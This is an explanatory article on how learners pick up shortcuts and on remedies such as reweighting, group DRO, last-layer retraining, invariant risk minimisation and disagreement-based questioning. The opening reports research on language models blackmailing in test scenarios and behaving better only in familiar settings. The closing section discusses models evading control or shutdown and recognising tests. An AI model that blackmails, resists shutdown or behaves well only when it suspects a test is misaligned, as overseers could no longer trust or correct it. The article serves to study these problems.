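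Two of their findings support this. A model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training had become attached to a particular character. Further training on made-up documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The explanation fits both findings well, though neither proves it.

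The researchers first tried the most direct remedy, fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced temptations very similar to those in the tests and did nothing wrong. This worked surprisingly badly, reducing the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the answers in similar scenarios also discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%. A model trained only on the actions could fit the examples without learning anything about why blackmail is wrong, for instance by ignoring the opportunity and continuing its assigned work.

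Conversations can still teach a model how to behave when it uses tools. The researchers wrote examples in which a user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice without using tools. Training on 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this material reduced misbehaviour as much as training on 85 million tokens of the scenarios with ethical reasoning. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training.

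So whether training carries over from conversation to tools depends on more than how similar the two settings look. Examples of good actions may not convey the reasons behind them, even in the right setting, and examples from a different setting sometimes can. More varied training settings also helped. In another experiment, the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to conversations used for reinforcement learning, and behaviour in the tests improved slightly faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

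Again, a low score on the original tests didn't reliably show how broad a rule the model had learned. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. The account covers one company's models and tests, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of the methods work.

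Later models still had gaps of this kind. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in The Decoder, says that some kinds of misuse appeared in trials where the model operated a graphical interface but were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. Opus 4.5 had shown similar results. Anthropic concluded that its standard training was probably less effective in that setting, so a model's refusals in conversation are weak evidence of how it will handle the same request in a spreadsheet program.

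## Correcting the rule

How to correct a rule that fails on green apples depends on what data are available. If the sample has a few green apples, the learner can give each of them more weight than a red apple. If it has none, someone may be able to collect or make some, or to compare several collections in which the link between colour and kind of fruit varies in strength. When none of this is possible, the learner can still look for cases on which the rules that fit the sample disagree, and ask a person about them.

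### Giving rare cases more weight

Suppose a sample of 100 apples includes 5 green ones, and the learner will work in a town where 30% of the apples are green. *Reweighting* gives each example a weight equal to its kind's share of the target population divided by its kind's share of the sample. Each green apple gets a weight of 0.30/0.05 = 6, and each red one gets 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74, so the green apples count as 30 and the red ones as 70. A rule that is wrong about every green apple and right about every red one has an error rate of 5% on the original sample but 30% on the weighted one, as it would in the town.

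After reweighting, every average depends heavily on five apples. The *effective sample size* measures the loss of precision. It is roughly the number of equally weighted apples that would give an average with the same random error, and the usual formula divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

100² / (5 × 6² + 95 × 0.74²) ≈ 43.

If only one of the hundred apples were green, its weight would be 30 and the effective sample size would be between 10 and 11. If none were green, the weight would be 0.30 divided by zero, which is undefined, so reweighting cannot help with a case that is missing from the sample.

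Even 43 is too high for a question about green apples alone, because there are still only five of them. If a rule gets all five right, the exact 95% upper bound on its error rate for green apples is 45%.

Reweighting can also have no effect because the learner already classifies every example correctly. The linear program that gave colour a weight of 2/3 and shape a weight of 5/3 classified its one green apple correctly but would have rejected a misshapen green apple. Counting the green apple a thousand times would not change the rule the program eventually reaches, because that rule already meets the requirement for that apple. Sagawa and colleagues cite experiments in which reweighting had little effect on neural networks unless something kept the networks from fitting the sample perfectly.

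### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, minimises the error of the group with the highest error, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error. The program keeps a number for each group, raises it when the group's error is high, and adjusts the network more strongly for examples from groups with high numbers. These numbers depend on each group's error as well as on how common the group is, while the weights in the apple calculation depend only on how common it is.

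When Sagawa and colleagues let networks train until they fitted every example, group DRO had almost no training error left to reduce. Its accuracy on the worst group of celebrity faces was 41.1%, the same as for ordinary training. The method worked much better with a strong penalty on large weights, which kept the network from fitting every training example. On the Waterbirds images, ordinary training with this penalty did poorly on the rare cases, with 21.3% accuracy on its worst group, while group DRO reached 84.6%.

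The researchers then compared the methods after searching for the best settings for each. The table gives test accuracy in the worst group.

| Collection | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity faces | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO reduced average accuracy on Waterbirds from 97.0% to 93.5%, which is a reasonable loss if waterbirds on land matter. Reweighting did worse than ordinary training on the sentence pairs, apparently because it gave the rarest group too much weight and the others too little. Better weights may not always solve this. In a small artificial example in the paper, any choice of weights leads to a worst-group error of 1.0, although a rule with a worst-group error of 0.6 exists.

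Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, so somebody must have recorded the background behind each bird. It also cannot reduce the error on a group with no training examples.

### Retraining only the last layer

A typical image network computes a few thousand features of a picture. Its last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to choose an answer. A network that classifies birds by their background may never have learned features that describe the birds, or it may have learned them but given them too little weight.

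Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the second explanation is often right. They trained a network on images in which every waterbird was in front of water and every landbird in front of land. On ordinary test images, its accuracy was 38.4% for the group it classified least accurately. On test images that showed the birds against plain grey, its accuracy for the worst group was 94.6%.

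One remedy is to keep the trained features, discard the last layer and train a new one on a small set with equal numbers from every group. If a linear fruit classifier had weights of 0.3 on colour and 0.1 on shape, retraining it on equal numbers of red apples, green apples, red pears and green pears would change the weights to 0 on colour and 1 on shape.

On Waterbirds, retraining the last layer on a balanced set raised accuracy in the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, about the same as the best published result for group DRO. The researchers also trained a network on images that included no birds on unusual backgrounds, and its accuracy in the worst group was only 31.9%. Retraining its last layer on a balanced set, with 56 images from the smallest group, raised this to 89.9%. The network had therefore learned the right features but underused them, and correcting this required only a small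 number of the missing cases.

The method depends on the network having already learned useful features. When the networks were not first trained on ImageNet, the results on Waterbirds were much worse, although those on the celebrity faces remained good. Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated the experiments that paired a digit with a photograph of a car or truck. They could reliably recover the photograph's class from the network's features when the digit predicted the class 99% or 95% of the time, but not when it did so perfectly.

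Retraining only a network's last layer may also be too small a change to correct the rule. When shown images whose shape and texture suggested different objects, a standard network classified them by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%.

Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues list Waterbirds results from two other teams. One team found a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO, while the other found 85.5% and 87.1%. A much simpler method, which discards examples until all groups are the same size, reached 89.1% with only 224 of the 4,795 training images. Someone who has a few examples of the missing cases could reasonably try balancing the sample or retraining the last layer before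 anything more elaborate.

### Adding variety to the sample

If the sample has no green apples, the most direct remedy is to collect some. Similarly, according to *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), when a classifier trained on photographs often gets cartoons wrong, the easiest solution in practice would be to label a small collection of cartoons. In the game CoinRun, too, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents.

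But nobody can list every kind of case that is missing. Del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025), in *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, found that variety in the sample can also help with kinds that it still lacks. They generated pictures of spheres, cubes and cylinders in various colours, materials and sizes. A model received each picture with a written description and had to fill in the words that were hidden. In training, cubes appeared only in some colours and cylinders only in others, with some overlap in certain experiments. The researchers then tested the model on the combinations they had left out.

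With 8 colours in the training pictures, the model named shapes almost perfectly for combinations of shape and colour it had seen. For combinations missing from the training pictures, its accuracy was 99 percentage points lower, far below the 33% expected from guessing. It had evidently learned to infer the shape from the colour. Using more pictures of the same kind made the result slightly worse.

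Increasing the number of colours from 8 to 216 raised accuracy on missing combinations by 89 percentage points (the caption to the paper's graph gives 86). A model trained on a quarter as many pictures, but with 216 colours, still did far better than one trained on the full set with 8. The model also got better at naming the materials and sizes of objects in unfamiliar combinations, and 27 colours were enough for most of that improvement. However, its accuracy at naming colours in familiar combinations fell by about 6 points, as it now had 216 possible answers.

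The *mutual information* between colour and shape, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other, predicted performance better than the model's capacity to memorise did. Models did better when mutual information was low, but more colours helped even when it stayed about the same. The experiments did not support the explanation that the model could memorise which of 8 colours went with which shape but had no room to do so for 216. Making the 8-colour model smaller reduced its accuracy, and making the 216-colour model larger increased it.

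This suggests that adding yellow, pink and striped apples and pears to the fruit learner's sample could help, even if no green apples are available. The result comes from artificial scenes and one type of model, so the gain may not be the same with real fruit. The learner still needs to be tested on green apples.

### When altered examples teach a new error

Del Río and colleagues also shifted the hues of the training pictures at random, which improved the naming of shapes in missing combinations by up to 15 points. This is a form of *data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of examples to the sample. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing a feature. The more a property varies at random in training, the less a learner can use it, so randomizing a property helps only if it was the shortcut.

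The same alteration does harm if the learner needs the altered property. Random hue shifts would help a program tell apples from pears by shape, but would hinder one that has to tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. In the experiments, limiting each picture to three colours improved accuracy in naming shapes by up to 14.8 points but reduced accuracy in naming colours by up to 14.3.

Altering an example can also make its label wrong. For instance, a program that turns pictures of handwritten digits upside down will produce many nines labeled "six".

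Edited pictures can contain a new shortcut. Recolouring photographs of red apples to make green ones may leave a faint outline. If no pears have that outline, the learner can get every edited example right by looking for it and still fail on real green apples. Recolouring pears as well removes this shortcut, and testing the learner on a few photographs of real green apples can show whether the fix worked.

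### Comparing collections that differ

When nobody can make new cases but several collections exist from different places, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues propose using the differences between the collections (*Invariant Risk Minimization*, 2019). In their example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country and 90% in another stand on green pasture. The link between cows and grass varies by country, while the features that make an animal a cow stay the same.

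The fruit learner could compare two orchards that each grow equal numbers of apples and pears. In orchard A, 80% of the apples are red and 80% of the pears are green. In orchard B, both figures are 90%. Shape correctly identifies 75% of the fruit in each orchard, because some of it is misshapen. If the learner merges the data from both orchards and can use only one feature, it will choose colour, which is right 85% of the time. In a third orchard, where only 10% of the apples are red and 10% of the pears are green, colour would be right 10% of the time, and shape would still be right 75% of the time.

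Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features whose relationship to the answer is the same in every collection. In symbols, it looks for a way Φ of turning each case X into features so that, for every possible value h,

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in all collections,

where Y is the answer. With Y equal to 1 for an apple and 0 for a pear, the average for red fruit is 0.8 in orchard A and 0.9 in orchard B, so colour fails. For round fruit it is 0.75 in both, so shape passes.

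In practice, the program minimises its total error plus a penalty. To calculate the penalty, it multiplies all its scores by a number w, set to 1, and measures how much a slight change in w would reduce the error in each orchard. The penalty grows with these possible reductions. A colour rule with the right confidence for the merged orchards is too confident in A and not confident enough in B, so a smaller w would reduce the error in A and a larger one would reduce it in B. A rule based on shape can avoid the penalty, since w = 1 is best in both orchards.

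Arjovsky and colleagues also give an example with causes and effects. A quantity X1 influences Y, which also varies randomly with variance σ², and Y in turn influences X2, with random variation of variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X1 alone is always X1 itself. The best linear prediction from both is

X1/(σ² + 1) + σ²X2/(σ² + 1).

This gives X2 a weight of about 0.91 if σ² is 10 and 0.95 if it is 20. An ordinary learner with data from both settings therefore relies mainly on X2, which is an effect of what it is trying to predict. Similarly, a fruit's price label may identify the fruit very reliably until the shop changes its prices.

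Training for the worst collection, as group DRO would if each collection were a group, doesn't solve this problem. It amounts to training on some weighted mixture of the collections, and here a rule learned from any such mixture gives X2 a large weight.

IRM requires the useful relationship to stay the same everywhere the learner will be used, including places it has no data from. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) states this formally as an assumption about all environments. The shortcut must also vary between the collections. If both orchards grew only red apples and green pears, colour would pass the test as easily as shape.

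### How well invariance works in practice

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped develop IRM, compared it with ordinary training and seven other methods on seven sets of image collections. They left out one collection at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, training 45,900 networks in all. The table shows average accuracy on the collections left out.

| Test | How the researchers chose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM | Group DRO |
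|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven sets | On data like the training data | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| All seven sets | With help from the test collection | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Coloured digits only | On data like the training data | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Coloured digits only | With help from the test collection | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, whichever way the researchers chose the settings. Ordinary training also beat previously published results for specialised methods, probably because the researchers used larger networks, strong data augmentation and careful tuning.

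The coloured digits come from the original work on IRM, and their link between colour and answer changes from one collection to another. IRM had a clear advantage on these digits, but only when the researchers used examples from the test collection to choose its settings. Someone with such examples could also use them to retrain the last layer.

This comparison shows that having several collections is no reason to expect IRM to beat well-tuned ordinary training. It does not show that the idea of invariance is wrong, because the other six sets may not have contained the problem that IRM addresses. Their collections differed mainly in the style or setting of the pictures, and probably not in how the picture determined the answer.

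*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) and *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) both build on the method. The second paper describes an earlier variant called ZIN, which uses additional information about the examples, such as a delivery date for fruit, to work out how to divide them into collections. A user should still compare any new variant with ordinary training, using a collection held out from both.

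All these methods rely on assumptions that the sample cannot confirm. Arjovsky (2019) writes in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* that the problem cannot be solved without assumptions about the task. A useful assumption must be weak enough to be true often and strong enough to improve the learner's answers.

### Asking about the disputed case

A learner without any of these resources can ask a person, but it has to ask the right question. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions*, a page on an AI alignment reference site, illustrates this with an old fable about a network that had supposedly learned to find tanks in a forest. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network had learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

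Many methods for choosing questions ask about cases near the boundary of the current rule. A network that distinguished pictures by brightness might therefore show its user meaningless patterns of medium brightness. The user would say that they contained no tanks, and the network would conclude that tanks appear only in very bright pictures. Similarly, a fruit learner with a colour rule might ask about orange and brownish fruits, and learn exactly how red an apple has to be. Arbital suggests that the learner should look for a second plausible rule instead, for example by blocking the one it has learned and trying to learn another.

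*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a similar method. It needs the labelled training sample and a set of unlabelled cases from the target population. The network has two *heads*, or sets of output weights, which share the rest of the network. Training requires both heads to get the labelled examples right and rewards them for giving unrelated answers on the unlabelled cases.

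Suppose the sample has only red apples and green pears, and the pile has equal numbers of red apples, green apples, red pears and green pears. If both heads use colour, one head's answer determines the other's, and their mutual information is one bit, the maximum for two yes-or-no answers. It is also one bit if the second head still uses only colour but always gives the opposite answer on the pile. If one head uses colour and the other uses shape, their answers on the pile are independent, and the mutual information is zero. Minimising it therefore encourages the heads to use different features, which rewarding disagreement alone would not do.

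The learner then selects the cases on which the heads disagree most, such as a green apple, and a person labels them. If the label is "apple", the learner keeps the shape head, and otherwise it keeps the colour head.

One label is enough here only because there are two heads. A learner that considered all four rules that fit the examples would also need a label for a red pear.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on tasks in which a shortcut predicted every training label perfectly. With 4 labels from the target population, it did better than two fine-tuning methods that used 128. On Waterbirds, it improved accuracy in the worst group by more than 15% when nobody had recorded the backgrounds. Each training step took roughly twice the usual time and memory.

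A person can sometimes choose between the heads without new labels, by looking at which parts of a picture affect each head's answer. The paper mentions a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place. A doctor who saw that one head responded to the drain and the other to the lung would know to keep the second.

### What questions cannot settle

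Unlike group DRO, asking about disputed cases does not require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. However, the pile has to contain cases on which the rules disagree. If it came from a supplier that removes green apples, the heads could agree on every case in it while using different features. The correct rule may also depend on a feature that neither head uses and no person has thought of. And if the shop assistant who records green fruit as pears answers the question, the learner will keep the wrong head.

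Another objection, from a commenter on the Arbital page, is that a reasonably capable system could predict what a person would say about the disputed picture, so the difficulty would be making it act on that prediction. If so, Arbital's proposal would be less necessary for a modern language model than for a simple classifier. A second commenter replied that a system cannot rely on such predictions while it is still learning from examples what a user is or wants.

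Questions also take up people's time, but an answer that settles a rule is worth much more than one that settles a single case. Suppose an answer costs £1 and each misclassified apple costs 50p. If the learner has no idea whether to use colour or shape, asking about one green apple saves an expected 25p on that apple, which is less than the answer costs. But the same answer applies to all 100 green apples in the shops, which raises the expected saving to £25.

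If no answer is available in time, the learner can decline to classify the cases on which its rules disagree, which is called *abstention*. In the town, it would classify the 900 red apples and leave the 100 green ones to a person. Evaluating abstention requires measuring how often the learner declines as well as how often it is wrong, because a learner that always declines never makes a mistake. In the factory that counts screws, a model that declined on every part with a missing screw would be very useful, since people would have to check only one part in a hundred.

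Abstention works only if the rules disagree where they are wrong. A red tomato is both red and round, so the colour head and the shape head would both classify it as an apple, and the learner would not abstain.

### Filling gaps in what language models learn about values

The most important cases missing from a language model's training data may be ones that no developer can safely collect, such as whether a system that controls a power grid accepts being shut down. In 2026, researchers discussed two proposals for such cases. One would broaden the training data, and the other would teach AI systems how to extend human values to new situations.

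The first proposal is to add made-up scenarios to the training data about high-stakes decisions, including whether to evade human control, what to do with great power and how to reason about one's own goals. Developers would also vary details that should not affect the decision, such as the scenario's length and setting, much as del Río and colleagues varied colours. Only a small share of the data would need to change, so the cost might be low.

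Critics worry that a model would learn to recognise such scenarios as tests. The scenarios are equally consistent with the rules "behave well" and "behave well when the situation looks like a test". Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently in scenarios like its training data than in very different ones, which gives some support to this worry. Varied settings might make the second rule harder to learn, but nobody knows how much variety would be enough.

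It is also unclear which features to vary. Fruit has a few obvious ones, but situations described in text can differ in many more ways. And if developers train on the decisions that matter most, they can no longer use them as an independent test.

Another objection is that the new examples may conflict with the rest of training. If most of a model's training rewards succeeding at tasks by any means, the effect of examples in which it claims to want only to help may not last once it reasons carefully about its goals. Supporters of the proposal accept this risk and want experiments on it before models become more capable.

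The second proposal starts from a difference between facts and values. A learner that predicts the colour of an apple can check its prediction by looking, but there is no similar check on whether it has extended a value correctly. Its supporters therefore want to build systems that follow an explicit procedure:

1. Notice that a situation does not fit the familiar concepts.
2. Work out which features of it matter.
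3. Weigh them and reach a decision.

The first step alone would be useful, because the system could then stop and ask a person. The second is harder, since a description can leave out what matters. Someone who hears only about "a small green thing from the fruit counter" cannot tell whether it is an apple, however carefully they reason about the word "apple". Anthropic found that examples with ethical reasons worked better than examples of good behaviour alone, which suggests that training can help with the third step.

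The proposal has no working method yet, and critics ask how anyone would verify that a system had extended values correctly. They also dispute the premise that current models cannot do this. Some argue that the models generalise less well than people, but that the gap is smaller than the proposal assumes.

A system that could extend values to new situations would probably also be better at extending other concepts, which would make it more capable in general and possibly more dangerous. The proposal's supporters concede this and argue for developing the ability while the systems that have it are still weak.
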